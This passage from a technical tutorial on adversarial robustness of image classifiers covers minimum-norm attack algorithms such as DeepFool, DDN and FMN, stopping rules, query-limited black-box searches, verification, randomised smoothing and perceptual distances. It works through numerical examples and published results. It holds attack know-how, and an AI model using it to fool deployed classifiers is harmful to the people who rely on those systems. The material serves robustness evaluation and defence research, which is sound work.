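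−s(x) · ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖₂²

For the four-feature classifier, the approximation is exact. The single step is −(0.5/30)·w, with an L2 length of about 0.091.

When the score is curved, the search takes several steps. Suppose an input has one value, there is no box constraint, and a change of δ gives the score e^(−δ) − 0.5. The score reaches zero at δ = 0.693, and successive linear approximations give 0.5, 0.676 and 0.693. The steps approach the boundary but may not cross it, so the researchers multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

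With more than two classes, the program computes the distance to the approximate boundary with each rival class and moves the input to the nearest one. This requires a gradient for every class it considers. Replacing the L2 norm with the appropriate dual norm adapts the method to other norms.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the L-BFGS penalty method and the fast gradient sign method. The sizes in this table are average L2 lengths relative to the length of the image, and the times are for one image:

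| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS penalty method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 0.11 s | 25%, over 4 s | 100%, 0.02 s |
| Network In Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 2.4%, over 50 s | 12%, 0.18 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 0.8 s | not tested | 4.7%, 0.08 s |

The comparison with DeepFool puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage. That method is designed for L∞, and the researchers used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so most images were changed more than necessary. Under L∞, its perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's on the four networks tested. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, and DeepFool's main advantage there is speed, since it usually needed fewer than three steps.

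DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest route from the *current* point to an approximate boundary, but when the true boundary is curved, the steps can point in different directions, and their sum may be longer than the shortest route from the original image to the boundary.

Other methods reach the boundary and then move along it towards the original input. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* describes two of them, the Brendel–Bethge attack and Fast Adaptive Boundary. Both converge in relatively few steps, but each step requires solving a fairly computationally demanding optimisation problem, and the Brendel–Bethge attack also needs a misclassified input to start from.

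### Moving the budget during the search

Carlini and Wagner compared their L∞ method with a fixed-budget search that takes small gradient-sign steps, repeated at different values of ε. For random target classes, the search's perturbations had an average size of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.16 and 0.013 for their own method. Repeating a fixed-budget search is therefore a reasonable alternative, though each new ε needs another run.

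Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, change ε at every step of a single run. Their method, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1 and repeats the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a set length and add it to δ.
2. If the perturbation before this step changed the label, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
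3. Rescale δ to an L2 length of exactly ε.
4. Clip the image to valid values and round it to whole brightness levels.

The program returns the smallest perturbation that changed the label. It needs no c, because the gradient only sets the direction of δ and the rule in step 2 sets its length.

On the four-feature classifier, δ always points along −w, so the score is 0.5 − 5.48ε. This example starts at ε = 0.1 to keep the numbers short, and it leaves out rounding. The first score is −0.048, a success, so ε falls to 0.095. That also succeeds, with a score of −0.020. The next value, 0.0903, fails with a score of 0.006, so ε rises to 0.0948, which succeeds. From then on, successes and failures alternate. Each pair multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful values fall by 0.25% every two steps. After about 30 more steps they reach 0.0915, close to the exact 0.0913.

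Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), the method introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, gets near the boundary sooner. Until it has found a success, it sets ε from a linear estimate:

ε = ‖δ‖ + (margin at x + δ) / (dual norm of the margin's gradient)

For the four-feature classifier, the first estimate is 0.5/5.48 = 0.091 under L2 and 0.5/10 = 0.05 under L∞, and both are exact. After the first success, FMN shrinks or enlarges ε by a percentage, as DDN does, but the percentage gets smaller during the run, which reduces the alternation between success and failure.

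FMN also works for L0, L1 and L∞. DDN stretches or shrinks δ to length ε at every step, which makes it hard to explore other directions when only a few values may change. FMN uses an ordinary projection, which alters δ only if its norm exceeds ε. For L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and undoes the rest.

An FMN search can also start from an image of another class. It first bisects the line between that image and the original ten times, which locates a boundary crossing to within about a thousandth of the distance between them. The rest of the run refines the result.

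In 2026, Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, to the same purpose. Their version takes its first ε from the linear estimate. After a success, it shrinks ε towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure it enlarges ε. The step size changes in proportion to ε, so that the steps don't become too large for a shrinking region. At its checkpoints, the adapted version halves the step size and returns to the smallest successful perturbation, whereas the original Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss. The adaptation covers L1, L2 and L∞.

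### Adjusting the weight by the remaining margin

Bisection over c uses only the fact that a run succeeded or failed. An augmented Lagrangian method also uses how far the run was from success. Let m(δ) be the margin of the altered input. For a weight λ and a fixed positive number ρ, the program minimises

‖δ‖₂² + λ · m(δ) + (ρ/2) · m(δ)²

and then replaces λ with λ + ρ · m(δ). If much of the margin is left, λ rises a lot, and near the boundary it hardly changes. For the four-feature classifier with ρ = 0.2, starting from λ = 0, three rounds leave margins of 0.125, 0.031 and 0.008, while λ rises to 0.025, 0.031 and 0.033, on its way to 1/30. The squared term alone would never reach the boundary, since it leaves a margin of 0.5/(1 + 15ρ) for any finite ρ. The gain is that the weight corrects itself, without an upper limit to guess. A practical program can update λ after every gradient step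 instead of finishing each minimisation. Scionis and colleagues include a method of this kind, ALMA, for L1 and L2.

Primal–dual methods treat the search as a contest between δ and λ over the value of

‖δ‖ + λ · m(δ), with λ ≥ 0

One step changes δ to lower this value, and the next changes λ to raise it. λ grows while the classifier is right and shrinks once it is wrong. This needs fewer gradient computations because no inner minimisation has to finish. Some of these methods also use a proximal step, which handles the size term with a formula instead of a gradient. For L1, the formula moves each entry of δ towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. With an amount of 0.1, (0.3, −0.05, 0.12) becomes (0.2, 0, 0.02). This produces exact zeros, which ordinary gradient steps rarely do. Among the solvers that Scionis and colleagues tested, only FMN and a primal–dual proximal method cover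 all four norms.

General constrained solvers require fewer assumptions about the problem. Sequential quadratic programming, for example, replaces the perturbation's size with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves that problem, and repeats from the new point. DeepFool is closely related to this method, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note. A general solver can handle any smooth distance and several constraints at once, even if no projection formula exists, and it can measure how far the result is from satisfying each constraint. However, it needs more memory and time. A full table of second derivatives for a 299 × 299 colour image would have about 72 billion entries, so a solver for images has to approximate it from recent gradients, as L-BFGS does.

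### Cost, settings and size of the answer

Rony and colleagues compared three of the methods in untargeted searches under L2, using 1,000 images from each dataset. Carlini and Wagner's method used nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each. The average sizes cover successful searches only:

| Dataset | Method | Success | Average L2 size | Gradients | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
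| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 98 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 25 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 41 | – |
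| | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 | 99 minutes |

DDN's average perturbation was within 5% of Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST and smaller than theirs on the other two datasets, with a tiny fraction of the computation. More steps helped only a little; on ImageNet, running ten times as many steps reduced DDN's average perturbation by 6%.

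DeepFool's median perturbation on ImageNet had an L2 size of 0.27, smaller than DDN's 0.32. Spread over 268,203 values, 0.27 averages about an eighth of a brightness step per value, which an ordinary image file can't store. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images during the search but mention no rounding for DeepFool, so the comparison may favour DeepFool.

Carlini and Wagner had found the opposite ranking on the same type of network, Inception v3, where their attack's average distance was 0.32 and DeepFool's was 0.91. Part of the difference may come from their procedure, which approximated the easiest case by trying 100 target classes per image. But that doesn't explain why DeepFool's average was more than twice as large as in the later test, so a published distance evidently depends on the implementation as well as the method.

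The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. When Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's method on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, and networks with adversarial training often needed larger values. No single c suits every image, and a short search over c leaves few steps for each value. With a limit of 100 steps on ImageNet, the method's perturbations averaged 0.99 in size with one fixed c and 1.58 with four values of c, compared with 0.38 for DDN. The researchers had tuned the step size and starting c of Carlini and Wagner's method for each dataset to get its best results, but they used the same settings for DDN throughout.

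Short runs could fail on harder targeted searches. With 100 steps and a fixed c, Carlini and Wagner's method reached the most difficult target class for only 31.7% of MNIST images. DDN reached it for all of them.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* reports that FMN also works well across a wide range of settings. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FMN generally found smaller perturbations in less time than earlier methods under L0, L1 and L∞, and did about as well as the best of them under L2.

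There is only indirect evidence on how the 2026 version of Auto-PGD performs by itself. Scionis and colleagues used a program to divide 12,000 queries per image among several methods for the best combined result. The program gave the 2026 Auto-PGD 9,000 queries under L1 and 7,500 under L∞, but only 2,900 under L2, where a primal–dual method received 6,100. DDN received none, but it could still perform well by itself, because a method adds nothing to a combination if the others already find what it finds.

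Fast minimum-norm searches also made a different kind of adversarial training possible. Rony and colleagues trained networks on the closest adversarial examples that DDN could find, with a limit on the size of the perturbation. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their network kept 67.6% accuracy, against 56.1% for the one published by Mądry and colleagues. But Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs against L∞ perturbations, so testing it under L2 put it at a disadvantage.

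### Why the answer is only an upper bound

A search that finds a successful perturbation δ shows that the smallest distance d is at most ‖δ‖. It doesn't rule out a smaller successful perturbation, because it checks only a few points, following the gradient from one to the next.

A search that follows the gradient of the margin can miss the smallest change even when the classifier is linear. Take an input with two values, no box constraint and three classes, where the current class's score leads class B's by 1 − δ₁ and class C's by 5 − 10δ₂. B is the closest rival in score at the start, so the search changes only δ₁ and reaches the boundary at δ = (1, 0), a change of size 1. But the change δ = (0, 0.5) reaches the boundary with C and is half as large. DeepFool would find this smaller change because it compares distances instead of scores, and a targeted search for class C would find it too.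 On a neural network, DeepFool can also miss the smallest change, because it estimates distances from gradients at the current point, and a rival's score may start to rise only further away.

Running the search from several random starting points reduces the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner choose points no farther from the original image than the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far. Each new start may find a smaller one, but no number of starts can prove that the change found is the smallest possible.

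An attack can find a perturbation much larger than the smallest one that would fool the classifier. Rony and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with all three methods. The average L2 size was 4.96 for DeepFool, 2.08 for Carlini and Wagner's method and 1.84 for DDN. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's measured accuracy is 93.1% with DeepFool alone and 69.9% with DDN alone. Using the smallest perturbation that any of the three found for each image lowers it to 67.3%, so even DDN, the best on average, missed smaller perturbations for some images. On an undefended MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's method had the smallest average, so a tester can't assume in advance that one method will do best.

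A search can also fail completely on a network that isn't robust. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one, which makes the second network's scores much larger. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, the sum of the scores' absolute values rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounded to zero, and the L-BFGS penalty method stopped without finding anything. L-BFGS worked again when they gave it their own loss, which is based on scores. Their L2 method succeeded on every image. For random targets on MNIST, its changes had an average size of 2.2, compared with 1.76 for the undefended network, so the defence had increased the distance by about 25%, although earlier searches had made it look almost unbreakable.

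A lower bound on d requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. Carlini and Wagner describe such proofs as sound but much harder to carry out in practice. Where such a proof exists, d lies between the proven lower bound and the upper bound found by search, and a better search can only reduce the upper bound.

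## Deciding when to stop

A search for adversarial perturbations needs a stopping rule. The rule affects which perturbation the search returns and how to interpret a failure. One early method uses the perturbation budget as its stopping rule.

### The saliency-map method

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* describes a targeted search that changes few pixels but changes them a lot. For each pixel i, the program computes two rates. The first, aᵢ, is how fast the target class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter. The second, bᵢ, is how fast the other classes' scores rise in total. The pixel's saliency is

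aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise

Few pixels meet both conditions, so the program adds the rates of two pixels and computes a saliency for the pair. Suppose one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each has a saliency of 0 by itself, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a saliency of 26.55.

The search then works like this:

1. Compute the rates at the current image.
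2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest saliency.
3. Raise both by a fixed amount θ. The main experiments used θ = 1, which takes any pixel to full brightness.
4. Drop any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the list of candidates.
5. Repeat until the network outputs the target class, the rounds run out or no candidates remain.

The cap on altered pixels limits the number of rounds. The researchers raised it until this particular search's success rate stopped improving noticeably, and settled on 14.5%, which allows 56 rounds, or 112 altered pixels, on an MNIST image. In a separate test, people could still read digits with slightly fewer changed pixels.

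The researchers ran the search on 30,000 digits, once for each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 270,000 runs. The search reached its target class in 97.10% of them. The successful runs changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, so they needed about 16 of the 56 rounds.

Nearly 8,000 runs failed, but the limit of 112 pixels may still have been enough. The program never undoes a change, so a poor early choice permanently uses up part of that limit. Carlini and Wagner's elimination method needed to change far fewer pixels on MNIST.

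A version that darkens pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 runs, but the successful runs changed slightly fewer pixels on average, 3.62%. That average leaves out the failures, so a search that solves only the easier cases can seem to need fewer pixel changes than it does.

The four-feature classifier, with weights (4, −3, 2, 1) and a score of 0.5, shows how a cap can cause a failure. A simplified search changes one new feature per round by 0.1, in whichever direction lowers the score. In the first round it changes the first feature, which has the largest weight, and the score falls to 0.1. In the second round it also changes the second feature, which lowers the score to −0.2 and flips the label.

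If the program is allowed to change only one feature, it stops after the first round and reports failure. Lowering the first feature by 0.125 would flip the label within that limit, but the search misses this change because its step size is fixed at 0.1.

### Ways for a search to end

Most searches combine several of these rules:

| The search ends when | What a success gives | What a failure leaves open |
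|---|---|---|
| the label first changes | a perturbation up to one step larger than necessary along the path taken | – |
| the perturbation budget runs out | a perturbation within the budget | other perturbations of the same size |
| a set number of steps is complete | the best point found so far | whether more steps would have helped |
| the query budget runs out | the best point found so far | whether more queries would have helped |
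| the result stops improving | a perturbation that this search can't easily improve | better perturbations elsewhere |

Stopping when the label changes needs one of the other rules as a backup, because the label may never change. Projected gradient descent continues after the perturbation reaches ε, so it also needs a different rule.

The last rule needs a definition of "improving", such as a drop in the loss of at least 1% over the last 100 steps. Under any such definition, a search can stop on a flat stretch of the loss just before a steep one.

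### Stopping at the first flip or running on

Suppose an L∞ search on the four-feature classifier uses steps of 0.02 and ε = 0.08. After three steps, every feature has changed by 0.06, the score is −0.1 and the label has flipped. The search can stop at this first flip and return the perturbation, or it can take a fourth step, which brings the perturbation's size to 0.08 and the score to −0.3. Projection then keeps both values from changing if the search continues.

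Neither returns the smallest flip, which has size 0.05. With steps of 0.01, the search would have stopped at exactly 0.05, so the size at the first flip depends partly on the step size.

For robust accuracy at ε = 0.08, the two perturbations are equivalent because each shows that the classifier fails within the budget, so stopping early only saves computation. The smaller perturbation is better if the tester wants to know how far an input can move before the classifier gets it wrong, or wants the change to be hard to see.

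A more confident error is more likely to survive rounding or a shifted threshold, and it may also fool a different model. Suppose a second classifier has the same four weights but a constant of −2.0 instead of −2.2, so that the unaltered input scores 0.7. The perturbation of size 0.06 lowers this to 0.1 and fails, while the one of size 0.08 lowers it to −0.1 and succeeds.

Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, measured the same effect on CIFAR-10 networks. They computed L∞ perturbations on an undefended network and tested them on four defended ones:

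| Search | Success on the original network | Success on the four others |
|---|---|---|
| Six minimum-norm methods | 100% | 0% to 5.6% |
| PGD, trying ε in steps of 0.02 up to 0.3 | 100% | 59.0% to 99.9% |
| PGD with HORNET's adjustment of ε | 100% | 93.5% to 100% |

The table exaggerates the advantage of continuing past the decision boundary. The minimum-norm methods stopped at the boundary of an undefended network, and a change that small would probably not fool a defended network, whatever its direction. The other two methods could increase ε until they fooled the second network, and 0.3 is almost ten times the usual budget of 8/255. A fairer test would also scale up the minimum-norm perturbations until they fooled the second network, and then compare the sizes.

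### When only the outputs are visible

A tester who can't see inside a model has to learn about it through queries. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* described an opponent with a limited number or rate of trials. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) say such limits arise in practice because commercial services charge for queries and a burst of queries can set off an alert.

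If the model returns scores, a search usually starts at the original image and looks for a change that fools the model, so it may use up its query budget without finding one. If the model returns only labels, a search usually starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original. This search has a successful change from the start, and the query budget limits how small that change can become.

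More queries don't always bring a search close to the smallest change. Liu and colleagues ran a label-only search on ImageNet photographs until it had nearly stopped improving, and its perturbations for one network had a median L2 size of 1.63. When they restricted the same search to a smaller set of promising directions, the median fell to about 1.1, and the network's measured accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 fell from 39% to about 20%.

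HORNET adjusts the perturbation budget ε while keeping to a query budget. For each ε, it runs a fixed-budget search on a source model, whose gradients are available, and sends the result to the target model as a single query. It doubles ε until the target misclassifies the input, then bisects between the last failure and the smallest success. It stops when the queries run out or the perturbation can't shrink further.

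Suppose that ε starts at 1/255 and that the results fool the target whenever ε is at least 11/255:

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε × 255 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Target fooled? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

HORNET fails with a budget of 4 queries because it never tries an ε above 8/255. With 5 queries it returns a perturbation of size 16/255, and with 8 it returns one of size 11/255. A small query budget therefore limits how large an ε the search can try. Capping ε at 8/255 would make this search fail however many queries it had.

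The bisection assumes that if one ε works, every larger ε does too. This may not hold, because each run on the source model can end at a different perturbation, and one found with a larger ε may not fool the target.

Wu and colleagues allowed 20 queries per image and found that results were close to their best after 5 to 7. The attack needs few queries because it relies mainly on the source model's gradients to find perturbations. Each query requires another complete search on the source model, so computation still grows in proportion to the number of queries.

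### What a failed search shows

A failed search shows only that the points it checked don't fool the model. PGD with 20 random starts of 100 steps each checks about 2,000 points, but the region allowed under L∞ around an MNIST image has up to 2⁷⁸⁴ corners alone.

Some causes of a failed attack, such as a vanishing gradient or a bad step size, can be detected from the search itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) groups failures by how they disrupt the optimisation and proposes six indicators that detect them automatically, each with a matching fix. It covers more than 15 models in three application areas. Two of the failures affected many popular implementations but had not been reported before. If none of the indicators detects a problem, a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness, but it still isn't proof.

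### Proving that no perturbation works

A proof of robustness has to cover every allowed perturbation. Let M be the smallest margin that any perturbation within ε can produce at a given input. The model is robust at that input if M is above 0. A search gives only an upper bound on M, which is the lowest margin it has found. Verification computes a lower bound on M, and if that bound is above 0, the model is certified robust at that input.

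Verification is now a field with its own tools and contests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that ran their programs on hardware of equal cost.

Computing M exactly is very hard. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many tools therefore begin with a lower bound that is quick to compute. For example, interval bound propagation computes the range of each unit in a layer from the ranges in the layer before.

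This bound is exact for the four-feature classifier. With ε = 0.04, the score can't fall below 0.5 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.1, so the answer is certified.

With more layers the bound can be loose. For example, a network might have one input, x = 0, and two hidden units that both compute x + 1. If the score is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.5, it is always 0.5. When x may change by up to 0.3, each unit ranges from 0.7 to 1.3. Interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent and gives a lower bound of 0.7 − 1.3 + 0.5 = −0.1. Because this is negative, the bound fails to certify the answer, even though no change to x can alter it.

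Splitting the problem can fix this. For x between −0.3 and 0, each unit lies between 0.7 and 1.0, so the bound is 0.2. The bound is also 0.2 for x between 0 and 0.3, so the two halves together certify the answer. Branch and bound keeps splitting until it has certified every piece or found a real error in one. With unlimited time, it gives an exact verdict.

In practice, verification also needs a stopping rule. Kaulen and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. An image that reaches the limit has neither a proof of robustness nor a known adversarial perturbation, and it doesn't count towards certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and proved robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total verification time for one training method from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing how the training methods compared.

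Another kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant K, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. An input with score s then keeps its class within a radius of

|s| / K

For the four-feature classifier under L2, K is √30 and the radius is 0.091, which equals the size of the smallest change that flips the label. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but it is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, which makes the certified radius a quarter of what it could be.

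*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this loss by building the network from operations with a Lipschitz constant of 1, mainly rotations and shifts that preserve distances, and scales the design to two billion parameters.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this class. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019, as *RRISE* (2026) recounts, that when p is above 1/2 the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 radius of

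R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of its values lie below Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. With the same σ, the radius is 0.13 for p = 0.6 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst case, which is a flat decision boundary. Moving the input a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which equals 1/2 when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so its certificate is exact. With σ = 0.1, about 82% of noisy copies of the four-feature input are classified as "yes", which gives the same radius as before, 0.091.

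*Position* (2025) gives a version that also uses the probability q of the second most common class:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the radius is still 0.64. If the other classes share the remaining 10% so that q is only 0.05, the radius rises to 0.73.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius for σ = 0.5 shrinks from 0.64 to 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.63. *RRISE* reports that using up to 100,000 samples per image takes over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Unlike a guarantee based on a Lipschitz constant, this one has a small chance of being wrong.

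The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network, run once on an image without noise, may still be easy to fool. The certified radius is also measured in L2. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by just under 3 brightness steps each uses up a radius of 0.64. Covering the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, which requires p to be about 0.99975 when σ = 0.5.

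### The gap between proofs and searches

For a single network, the true robust accuracy at a given ε lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best search. The best published figures for the two usually come from different networks:

| CIFAR-10 budget | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | search (AutoAttack) | 93.6% | at most 75.28% |
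| L2, 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | proof | 92.7% | at least 81.7% |
| L2, 72/255 ≈ 0.28 | proof | 92.7% | at least 68.6% |
| L2, 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | proof | 92.7% | at least 55.8% |

The first row shows the most robust model in *VanillaBench* (2026), and the other rows show the largest CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained. Even the largest certified budget is below the customary L2 budget of 0.5. Rony and colleagues' much older network kept 67.6% accuracy under search at that customary budget. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of images at an L2 budget of 1, a third of the customary budget there, with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%.

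Kaulen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ perturbations of ε = 8/255 has barely improved since training with interval bounds began, and that the oldest methods are still competitive at this size. Published results may also be too favourable, because researchers in this area commonly tune their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, results were always worse.

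Part of the gap comes from loose proofs, and part comes from real differences between the networks. Training a network so that a proof succeeds usually lowers its ordinary accuracy, while the networks that do best under search are often too large to verify. Measuring the looseness alone requires certified and search-based accuracy for the same network at the same ε and in the same norm. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots both for one model and finds the certified curve well below the search-based one at small budgets. But its certificates are in L2 and its searches in L∞, so the distance between the curves doesn't show how much of the gap a better proof could close.

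## Testing whether the change goes unnoticed

A search can find a perturbation within ε that changes the classifier's output, and a proof can show that none exists, but neither shows whether people would notice a perturbation of that size. Researchers assume that people overlook perturbations with a small norm, and checking that assumption requires tests with people.

### How well a norm tracks what people see

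*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that closeness in an Lp-norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

A change doesn't need a small norm to go unnoticed. For example, moving one-pixel stripes sideways by one pixel is harmless but can have a large norm. In earlier work, slight shifts and rotations fooled image classifiers. A search limited to a small norm excludes such changes when their norm is large.

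A small distance between two images isn't sufficient to ensure that people see them as the same class. In online studies using norms and thresholds from earlier research, participants identified what images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed. They often assigned an altered image to a different class from the original, even though the distance between the two was below the threshold. This is worse than a visible change, because it breaks the assumption that small perturbations preserve the true class. The images in both datasets are small, so a few pixels can matter a lot, and the result may not hold for large photographs.

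The norm of a perturbation also doesn't measure how the change is spread across the image. The customary L2 budget for CIFAR-10 allows either a rise of 2.3 brightness steps (out of 255) in every colour value of every pixel or a change of about 128 steps in a single value. Hardly anyone would notice the slightly brighter picture, but the single change leaves a coloured dot.

### Distances meant to match perception

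Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of adversarial attacks, list several measures that researchers use to judge whether a change is visible. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is just the L2 norm in other units. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it equals

−20 · log₁₀(root mean square change)

so two perturbations of the same image with the same L2 size always get the same PSNR.

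The structural similarity index (SSIM) does add information. A program slides a small window over both images and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. For one window, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2κ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the original pixels, μ′ and σ′² are those of the altered pixels, and κ is the covariance between the two. The constants c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The program averages the result over all windows. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

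The next table shows the formula's results for three changes with the same root mean square size, 0.05. The textured window has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the flat window is uniform grey.

| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Textured window, every pixel brighter by 0.05 | 26 dB | 0.995 |
| Textured window, random noise | 26 dB | 0.970 |
| Flat window, the same random noise | 26 dB | 0.265 |

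SSIM penalises noise on a plain wall far more than noise on gravel, which fits how texture hides noise from people. But like the norms, it compares images position by position, so when the one-pixel stripes move sideways by one pixel, the covariance becomes negative and SSIM falls almost to −1.

Learned distances compare what a trained image network computes from the two pictures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced the best known, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). It works like this:

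1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of outputs to length 1.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each entry by a fixed weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

The researchers fitted the weights to human judgements. People saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version closer to the original.

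The survey also lists the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two whole collections of images. It can't limit the change to a single picture.

There is some evidence that learned distances match perception. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) ran a large study with people and found that one such distance correlated well with how visible adversarial changes were. But in *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) cite work by Stein and colleagues to warn that automated measures can predict human perception poorly. Stein and colleagues studied scores for computer-generated images, so their work doesn't directly contradict the 2021 result, but it is a reason to check a measure on the kind of change being tested.

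### Replacing the norm in the constraint

With a perceptual distance D, the fixed-budget problem becomes

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The most damaging perturbation then moves to places where people are less likely to see it. Suppose that a change to the first feature of the four-feature classifier is twice as noticeable as the same change to any other feature. A simple perceptual distance is then

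D = √(4δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + δ₄²)

The weights are (4, −3, 2, 1) and the score is 0.5, as before. Here are the smallest flips under L2 and under D:

| Smallest flip under | δ | L2 size | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.067, 0.05, −0.033, −0.017) | 0.091 | 0.147 |
| D | (−0.028, 0.083, −0.056, −0.028) | 0.108 | 0.118 |

The second perturbation is 18% longer but 20% less noticeable. It changes the first feature less, even though that feature has the largest weight.

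This D has an exact solution because it is a stretched L2 norm. A learned distance has no formula for the solution and no simple projection onto the allowed region, so the search has to use a penalty or an approximation. The allowed region may not be convex, and its shape varies from image to image. The usual formulas for certified radii don't apply to it.

A learned distance such as LPIPS makes the budget harder to interpret. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each colour value in an 8-bit image change by at most eight steps, while an LPIPS budget of 0.1 has no obvious meaning and depends on the network used to compute the distance. That network can also have adversarial examples. A search that uses its gradients may find an image with a small LPIPS distance from the original, even though a person sees an obvious difference. Anyone who uses a learned distance therefore still has to test the results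 with people.

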